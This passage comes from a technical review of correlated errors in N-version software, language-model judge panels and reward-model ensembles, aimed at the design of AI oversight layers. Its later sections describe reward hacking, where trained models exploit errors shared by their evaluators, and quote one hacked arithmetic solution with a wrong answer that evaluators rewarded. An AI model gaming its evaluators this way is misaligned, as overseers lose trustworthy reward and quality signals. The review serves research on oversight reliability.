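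Another objection, which matters more for a governance layer, is that Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two programs failed. If those two gave different wrong outputs, there would be no majority and the system would not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is reasonable for missile defence, but a governance layer that can abstain would benefit from seeing the disagreement. Still, they got identical results when they repeated the vote on each output value separately, which suggests that programs failing together usually had the same values wrong.

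### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs written in isolation can fail together. Of all the people who might write a given program, let θ(*x*) be the share whose version would fail on input *x*. Two versions picked at random each fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, these probabilities average E[θ] and E[θ²].

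If failures were independent, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])². It is actually E[θ²], and the difference is the variance of θ. Variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts, and equally common only when every input is equally hard. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that failures are independent.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.55. A single program is wrong on 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 10% of cases. Two programs are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, compared with 1% if they erred independently. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong on yes-or-no questions.

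| Number of programs | Every case equally hard | Two levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% |

Adding programs eventually makes the vote worse, because most programs are wrong on the hard cases and a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on them. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which seven is the best number of programs. They also show that voting beats a single program on average if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given case, is never above 0.5.

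The model applies to programs picked at random. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, so a designer who has tested many candidates could choose a pair that fails together less often than independent programs would.

### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

AI agents can now write dozens of versions of a program for less than it would cost to hire 27 programmers. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked five agent systems running 23 models to implement Knight and Leveson's specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

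Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line. Versions from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

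Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed 173 times. Ron and colleagues call the result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but the one bad program makes it weaker than they claim.

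Voting did little against the shared mistake. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so θ was 0.375 for those inputs. A group of three programs gets them wrong by majority vote if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 31% of groups. The shared mistake therefore causes an average of about 131 failures per group, nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

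### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 language models. Much of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models (349 models). For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Helm, they matched 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time.

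They then used a regression to estimate how features of the two models affect this rate. The last three rows below give the change in percentage points, holding the other measured features fixed.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Rate if wrong options are chosen at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average observed rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
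| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the developer in how often models made the same errors. A panel of strong models from different companies may therefore still share many mistakes. Some pairs were also unexpectedly similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

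The random rates are too low as a baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third. Two models that both err, independently of each other, would then pick the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The uneven appeal of wrong options could also explain part of the effect of accuracy, since a strong model may mainly miss questions with a very tempting wrong option.

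### CAPA

A useful measure of shared errors should also allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over questions. If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models would reach if they had the same average probabilities of being right, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For questions with *m* options,

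*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

Take two questions with four options each, and two models that each get one question right. Then *c*_exp is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.333.

| Answers | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Both right on question 1, same wrong option on question 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both right on question 1, different wrong options on question 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each right on a different question | 0 | −0.5 |

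Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. So the most capable models, which people are most likely to trust to check each other, had the most similar errors.

CAPA can't show why two models err together, because it compares them with models for which every question is equally hard. In the earlier example, two programs that have nothing in common except the questions agree on 86.5% of cases. Since *c*_exp is 82%, CAPA is 0.25, and this positive score comes entirely from the two levels of difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with capability. Difficulty could still explain much of the overall level of similarity.

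### Confident errors and correlated forecasts

Shared errors are most dangerous when the models are also confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions with four options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). Chance would give about 31%, allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters. GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, which is clearly above chance, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be luck.

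The models answered consistently on the questions they missed in common. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's repeated samples gave its majority answer, and about 78% of the Claude models' did. A self-consistency check would have accepted many of these errors, and a model from another company would often have given the same wrong answer. However, the sample is small, and some answer keys may be wrong. All four models missed the same six questions, and on one they all chose the same option.

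A larger number comes from forecasting, but it is weaker evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across the three pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise.

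Both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, which creates a correlation by itself. Suppose two forecasters ignore the question and each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and half the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with forecasts that have almost nothing in common. Spiro's better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

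### Adjusting for difficulty

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper published by the website Future Shock in August, tries to separate difficulty from other causes. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498, which looks like strong dependence. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is

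1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*s* − *d*)))

where *s* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is 2 below the difficulty has a 12% chance of being right, and one whose ability is 2 above it has an 88% chance. Subtracting the predicted probability from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) leaves a residual. The median correlation between two models' residuals was −0.018, so once the fit had accounted for difficulty, a typical pair showed almost no tendency to fail together.

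This finding covers only about 4% of the possible pairs, because the rest had too few questions in common to compare. However, a fresh test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small positive dependence (0.068) between models from different families, with an interval that excluded zero.

A deeper problem is that the fit estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false claim from the web, they will all miss a question about it, and the fit will rate that question as very hard even though a human expert might find it easy. The adjustment therefore counts shared errors as difficulty, so a residual correlation near zero cannot rule them out.

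A low residual correlation does not make voting safe either. In the example with two levels of difficulty, the programs err independently once the difficulty of the case is fixed, so no hidden common cause remains. Yet a majority of three is wrong on 6.4% of cases, and all three are wrong on 1.7%. If errors were independent across all cases, with the same average error rate, these figures would be 2.8% and 0.1%. On a hard case, most of the programs may be wrong, and the vote is then wrong whatever the reason for their errors.

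A governance layer's performance does depend on how hard the hard cases are. With θ at 0.55, three programs often disagree on them, and 74% of the wrong majorities come from split votes, compared with 17% of the right ones. Treating a split as a warning gives an AUROC of 0.79, not far below the 0.86 for independent errors. As θ approaches 1, the programs stop splitting on the hard cases, which become a blind spot like the one in the introduction, where the AUROC was 0.49. A layer that could recognize hard cases from the input would do better still. If it sent the hard tenth to a person, the majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of the rest.

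### Which kinds of diversity help

Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architectures as possible causes of the errors that models share, but the forecasting study cannot separate their effects. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more among models tuned to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to increase diversity. An ambiguous question can also cause errors. In the coding experiment, the specification was unclear about how to compare angles, and some programs failed because they followed a different interpretation from the reference program.

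Knowing who developed two models is a poor way to predict whether they will fail on the same cases. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but when Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups bore almost no relation to developer. Both findings can be true, because a shared developer can slightly increase shared errors on average without producing clear groups.

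Zinner also predicted that giving the models different sources of evidence would reduce joint failure more than replacing one model service with another. The prediction failed in both tests, with differences of −0.460 and −0.150 and intervals far from zero. This doesn't prove that changing companies works better, because each replacement changed several features of the service at once. A shared input can still do harm. In a separate stress test, severely conflicting instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common.

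A designer may do better to compare how the models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much smaller two models' answers to open-ended prompts become when compressed together instead of separately. A larger reduction means that the texts share more patterns. They corrected for how often each character appears, then tested whether the remaining difference between the answers predicted the two models' shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

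Across 38 models, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.216. A chance-corrected score for shared errors was 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 in the most different fifth. The correction allows for tempting wrong answers but uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining overlap may come from questions that are hard for both models. The method needs no known answers, so it is an easy way to shortlist specialists, but even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than the chance baseline predicted.

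## Panels of language models: how many independent votes they contain

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, a panel of nine provides fewer than nine independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many it provides.

### Nine judges and a thousand sentence pairs

The nine models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "The cat is asleep" contradicts "The cat is chasing a mouse". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. By that standard, each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong.

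Kohli scored each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of models. A correlation of 0 means that the two models' errors coincide no more often than chance, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey sampling turns this figure into a number of effective votes. If *n* judges err independently and each record has variance *v*, the average of the records has variance *v*/*n*. If every two judges have an error correlation of *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* instead. A smaller number of independent judges would give the same variance, and that number is

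effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the number of effective votes is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1/*r*, about 2.6. Five of these nine judges already supply 1.96 effective votes on average.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so a governance layer could have detected a disagreement on those 22. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Treating every split as a warning would have flagged 90% of the wrong majority answers but also 60% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65.

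Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge missed, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But the judges had a shared bias. In 26 of the 51 cases they reported a contradiction where most people saw none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the items.

Difficulty, at least as people experience it, explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This keeps each judge's error rate in each group but removes any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Zinner measured difficulty from the models' own answers, a weakness that Kohli avoids by using people's answers, although three groups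 are a coarse scale.

### Voting, weighting and the best single judge

The same judges then did three more tasks. The last column of the table is Kohli's estimate of how accurate the majority would be if the judges erred independently within each level of difficulty.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
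| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of a story | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a designer needs questions with known answers to identify that judge. Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94.

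Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). The best judges tended to misjudge the same items, and when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the average for panels of seven of the nine judges (2.09).

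Giving better judges more weight helped very little. On the first set of sentence pairs, weights based on known answers raised the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no known answers, lowered it to 70.7%, probably because it treated shared errors as evidence of skill. Across all four tasks, neither method closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual majority and a majority of independent judges.

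Kohli also estimates that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks. That comparison favours people because the answer key is their own majority opinion, so any mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

### The case for panels

Liu (2026) is much more optimistic in *LLMs as a Jury*. The jury has four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solves a problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common final answer wins.

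In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the experiment compared methods of choosing among them. Self-consistency chose the answer that appeared most often in the 12, while the jury chose the answer that the most jurors had reached on their own. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, self-consistency was right on 36.7% and the jury on 56.7%. No method could have done better than the jury, because the remaining problems had no right answer among the 12.

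The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only six of its 30 problems, but the jury gained the same 20 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions. With Qwen3-235B's solutions, the gains on the other six question sets ranged from 0.5 to 7.2 points. Adding stronger models does not fully explain the gain on AIME 2024. When Liu compared the jury with each of its members sampled repeatedly, so that average accuracy was the same on both sides, mixing the models still added 12 to 17 points. On AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, mixing them added almost nothing.

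Kohli and Liu reach different conclusions mainly because Kohli compares panels with independent voters, while Liu compares them with repeated samples from one model. In Liu's experiments, errors had an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different developers and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model. By Kohli's formula, Liu's jury of four different models provides about 1.7 effective votes, which is more than the 1.3 from four samples of one model but far fewer than four independent votes.

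The number of possible answers also affects how often wrong votes coincide. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that get it wrong will usually reach different numbers, and a right answer can win with two votes out of four. Kohli's sentence pairs each have only two possible wrong labels, so wrong votes often coincide.

### How often the jury was unanimous and wrong

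Liu also had the four models answer every question directly and counted the unanimous errors. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last column gives unanimous errors as a share of unanimous answers.

| Questions | Jury unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
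| MATH-500 | 85% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA | 13% | 3.0% | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 14.3% | 30% |

The rate of unanimous error was near zero on AIME and MATH-500 and higher on GPQA, which fits Liu's description of it as near zero on mathematics and higher on science. But the rate on OlympiadBench was higher than on GPQA. The GPQA rate looks low only because the jury seldom agreed on that benchmark. A governance layer that accepted the jury's unanimous answers on GPQA would have been wrong on nearly a quarter of them.

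The rates for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be too high. Liu inspected the six unanimous errors on GPQA and found that two were correct answers the automatic grader had failed to recognize. In a third case, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Another was a real shared mistake, in which all four models made the same wrong assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

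The jury's overall accuracy was also suspiciously low, at 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's four jurors, correctly answered 85% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions. The 14.3% probably reflects Liu's prompts and grading as well as the models themselves.

### A formula for unanimous error

Liu derives the rate of unanimous error from four numbers. These are the number of models *M*, their average accuracy *a*, the average correlation *r* between their errors, and *s*, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. With *k* = 1/*r* − 1 and *q* = 1 − *a*, the rate is

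*s*^*M* × (*qk* / *k*) × ((*qk* + 1) / (*k* + 1)) × … × ((*qk* + *M* − 1) / (*k* + *M* − 1))

The fractions give the chance that every model is wrong. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, errors are independent once a problem's difficulty is fixed. Liu assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and chooses the curve that produces the measured correlation.

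For four models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.5 and an *s* of 0.5, *k* is 1 and *qk* is 0.2, so the four fractions are 0.2/1, 1.2/2, 2.2/3 and 3.2/4. The first model is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the problem is probably hard, so the second is wrong 60% of the time. The third is wrong in 73% of the cases that the first two both missed, and the fourth in 80% of the cases that the first three all missed. Multiplying these gives a 7.04% chance that all four are wrong. The chance that four wrong models all give the popular wrong answer is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so the rate of unanimous error is 0.44%. If the models erred independently, it would be 0.2⁴ × 0.5⁴, or 0.01%.

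The rate of unanimous error depends heavily on *s*. In the example, a fifth model would cut the rate by more than half, to 0.18%. If every wrong answer came from the same misconception, *s* would be 1, the rate for four models would be 7.0%, and a fifth model would lower it only to 5.9%.

The formula assumes a single popular wrong answer, which is too simple for some questions. On MMLU-Pro, it predicts a rate of 41%, but the measured rate was 14.3%. Liu's refined version uses a separate probability for each common wrong answer and predicts 15.5%. Across the seven question sets, the refined predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. The largest error was on OlympiadBench, where the predicted rate was 2.2% and the measured rate was 4.0%.

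Measuring *a*, *r* and *s* for the formula still requires known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough. If the assumption about difficulty is right, the formula gives a steadier estimate than counting the unanimous errors in that sample, because at a rate of 0.44%, 300 problems would contain only one or two.

### What pairwise correlation leaves open

That assumption matters because accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how often all the models fail together. Chen proves this for any panel of three or more models. The table shows two invented panels of three models answering yes-or-no questions. The errors in each row are spread equally over the models.

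| Outcome | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 79% | 76% |
| Exactly one wrong | 12% | 21% |
| Exactly two wrong | 9% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 3% |

In panel A, each model is wrong in a third of the 12% and two-thirds of the 9%, which adds up to 10% of all cases. In panel B, each model is wrong in a third of the 21% and all of the 3%, which is also 10%. Any two models are both wrong in 3% of cases in either panel. The error correlation is therefore 0.22 in both, and each panel has 2.08 effective votes by Kohli's formula.

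Panel A has more wrong majorities than panel B (9% against 3%), but every one includes a dissenting vote, so its unanimous answers are always right. In panel B, every wrong majority is unanimous, so a governance layer that sends split votes to a person would catch none of them. The layer can't use the votes to distinguish the panels, because both are unanimous on 79% of cases and each model is the lone dissenter on 7%.

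Chen's own example is more extreme. It compares two panels of three models, in which each model is wrong half the time and the models' errors have no pairwise correlation. All three models fail together on none of the cases in one panel and on a quarter of them in the other.

Chen then looked for such hidden joint failures in 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model, fitted to the models' error rates and pairwise correlations, predicted 2.3%, and a simpler version with one average correlation predicted 2.1%. The simpler version was accurate for pairs of models, but its prediction fell further below the measured rate as the group grew. Using the ordinary correlation between records of 0s and 1s, as Kohli does, lowers the prediction to 0.16% and makes the gap look far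 larger. Chen attributes most of the difference to the unsuitable type of correlation.

The 5.2% is hard to reconcile with Liu's results on the same set of problems. There, Qwen3-235B solved all but seven of the 500 problems (98.6%) at least once in 12 attempts, so it must have solved at least ten of Chen's 17 joint failures. Strict grading or limits on answer length may account for some of the 17. This measurement affects the size of the gap but not Chen's proof.

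The rate of joint failure limits the accuracy of any system that must return one of its models' answers, because the system cannot be right when all of them are wrong. This holds whether it votes or picks a model for each question. A governance layer that can abstain could avoid giving a wrong answer in those cases, but only if it recognized them. Disagreement among the models may sometimes help it do so, since Chen counts a joint failure even when every model gives a different wrong answer.

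Multiple-choice questions can also hide joint failures. Chen gave 18 models 79 GPQA questions without the answer options, and all 18 failed on 10 of them (12.7%). When models answered the same questions as multiple choice, joint failure was close to zero. Luck may explain much of this difference. If 18 models each guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. One model's lucky guess is of little use if the governance layer cannot distinguish it from an answer based on knowledge.

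### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Luck also affects a result from Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had picked options at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The 98.4% is therefore very weak evidence of collective knowledge, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know almost all the answers and that voting cannot extract them.

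The paper also concludes that voting does not help. The majority vote did worse than the best model, but the models averaged 74.6%, and only four of the 15 scored higher than the vote. A designer who did not know which models were good at Colombian law would have done well to use the majority vote.

The models' errors overlapped heavily. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. All 15 models missed the same five questions, but not all of these show a shared gap in knowledge. One depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific answer.

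### What robust averaging can repair

Many panels give scores instead of votes, and a single absurd score can distort the average. Suppose three judges rate an answer from 0 to 4. Two give it a 3, and the third malfunctions and gives it a 0. The average is 2, but the median is still 3. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends the use of the median to judges that rate several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Its method, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores.

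In one test with three judges, 30% of the judges' ratings were corrupted by randomly setting the score for each quality to the top or bottom of the scale. The geometric median had about 19% less error than the average. With much more extreme scores, its error was up to 540 times smaller, but most of those scores were far outside the rating scale, and a simple range check would have rejected them. When nothing was corrupted, the geometric median had at most 6.4% more error than the average, a small loss of accuracy given the protection it provides.

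The protection holds only while fewer than half of the judges are badly wrong about the same answer. Shared errors can break that condition. If all three judges give a 4 to an answer that deserves a 1, the average and the median are both 4.

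## Reward models that share an error, and why their scores cannot reveal it

An error that all the judges share does more harm when another model is searching for answers that score well. Such searches are routine in training language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a *reward model* to predict those preferences as a score. They use the score to improve a language model in one of two ways. In best-of-K selection, the model writes K answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates, so the score can rise without the answers getting better, which is called reward hacking. An obvious defence is to average several reward models, so that a bad answer scores well only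 if most of them overrate it.

### Five pretrainings and 25 reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, an early test of this defence, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the data for a task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning.

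On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when they chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models picked the same summary only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 57% of the time if they shared it. With 64 summaries to choose from, a single reward model's pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences made these comparisons, so it may have missed some of the same errors.

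Some exploits survived even in the more varied ensembles. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Training against three of the five members separately also raised the share of lists, so averaging their scores could not remove the effect.

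Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the scores vary, doesn't solve this problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes such rules as pessimism because they lower the reward when the reward models are uncertain. But if every member overrates lists, even the lowest score is too high, and the scores vary little, so the penalty is small. Counting lists did reveal that the assistant had changed, but that count doesn't depend on the scores.

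### Training against four evaluators

Using models from different developers may not be enough either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems without using the known answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with known answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

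They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found templates for wrong solutions that most evaluators rewarded.

The paper includes one hacked solution but doesn't state which run it came from. In the problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and free delivery requires an $18 order, so the right answer is $3. The solution gives the answer as 12 before doing any calculation, lists the current total as $18, and then writes "18 - 18 + 12 = 12".

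With a single evaluator, the researchers prevented the collapse by putting the known answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems, and was only slightly worse with 1%. So few may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which falls steeply as that probability nears zero. If a template raises the probability from 95% to 99% on 99% of problems, the average reward rises by about 0.041. If the evaluator knows the answer on the other 1% and its probability of "Yes" falls from 95% to 1%, the average reward drops by about 0.046, which slightly outweighs the gain.

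### Shared and separate error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically which errors an average removes. Suppose *J* judges score an answer on a common scale, and judge *j* gives it

score = *q* + *c* + *u*ⱼ

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is an error that all the judges share, and *u*ⱼ is that judge's own error. The errors average zero over the possible answers to a prompt and are independent of each other, and every judge's own error has the same variance, Var(*u*).

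The panel's average score has an error of *c* plus the average of the judges' own errors. Averaging *J* independent errors divides their variance by *J* but leaves *c* unchanged, so

error variance of the average = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

Disagreement is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average. Both *q* and *c* cancel out of this distance, which leaves *u*ⱼ minus the average of all the *u*'s. The variance of that difference is Var(*u*) − 2Var(*u*)/*J* + Var(*u*)/*J*, which gives

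expected disagreement = (*J* − 1)/*J* × Var(*u*)

The table applies both formulas to two panels of four judges.

| Panel | Var(*c*) | Var(*u*) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 1 | 0.1 | 1.025 | 0.075 |
| Only separate error | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The panel with mostly shared error disagrees a tenth as much as the other, but its error variance is four times as large. A governance layer that trusted the panel with less disagreement would therefore choose the wrong one. Adding judges could bring the other panel's error variance arbitrarily close to zero, but could never bring the shared-error panel's below 1. By Kohli's formula, the four judges count as 1.07 effective votes if their error is mostly shared and 4 if it is all separate.

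High disagreement can also be harmless. One judge may give every answer to a prompt an extra point, which increases disagreement but doesn't change which answer wins. A governance layer has to remove such offsets before it can use disagreement to measure even the errors that the judges don't share.

The shared error can come from the judges' instructions as well as their training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, rewarding it for meeting the criteria in a written rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

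About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less factually correct and much less concise. Those judgments may also be biased, so they don't establish how much worse the trained model was. But they suggest that an incomplete rubric can push judges from three companies in the same direction.

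### What the scores cannot show

Every judge's score contains the sum *q* + *c*, and no score contains either quantity alone. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that the scores cannot identify the shared error. Let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the possible answers to a prompt. Add *h* to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Writing *e*ⱼ for judge *j*'s total error, *c* + *u*ⱼ, the new score is

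(*q* + *h*) + (*e*ⱼ − *h*) = *q* + *e*ⱼ

which is the old score. Disagreement, the covariances between judges and anything else that the layer could calculate from the scores also stay the same. Yet the error of the panel's average has changed by *h*.

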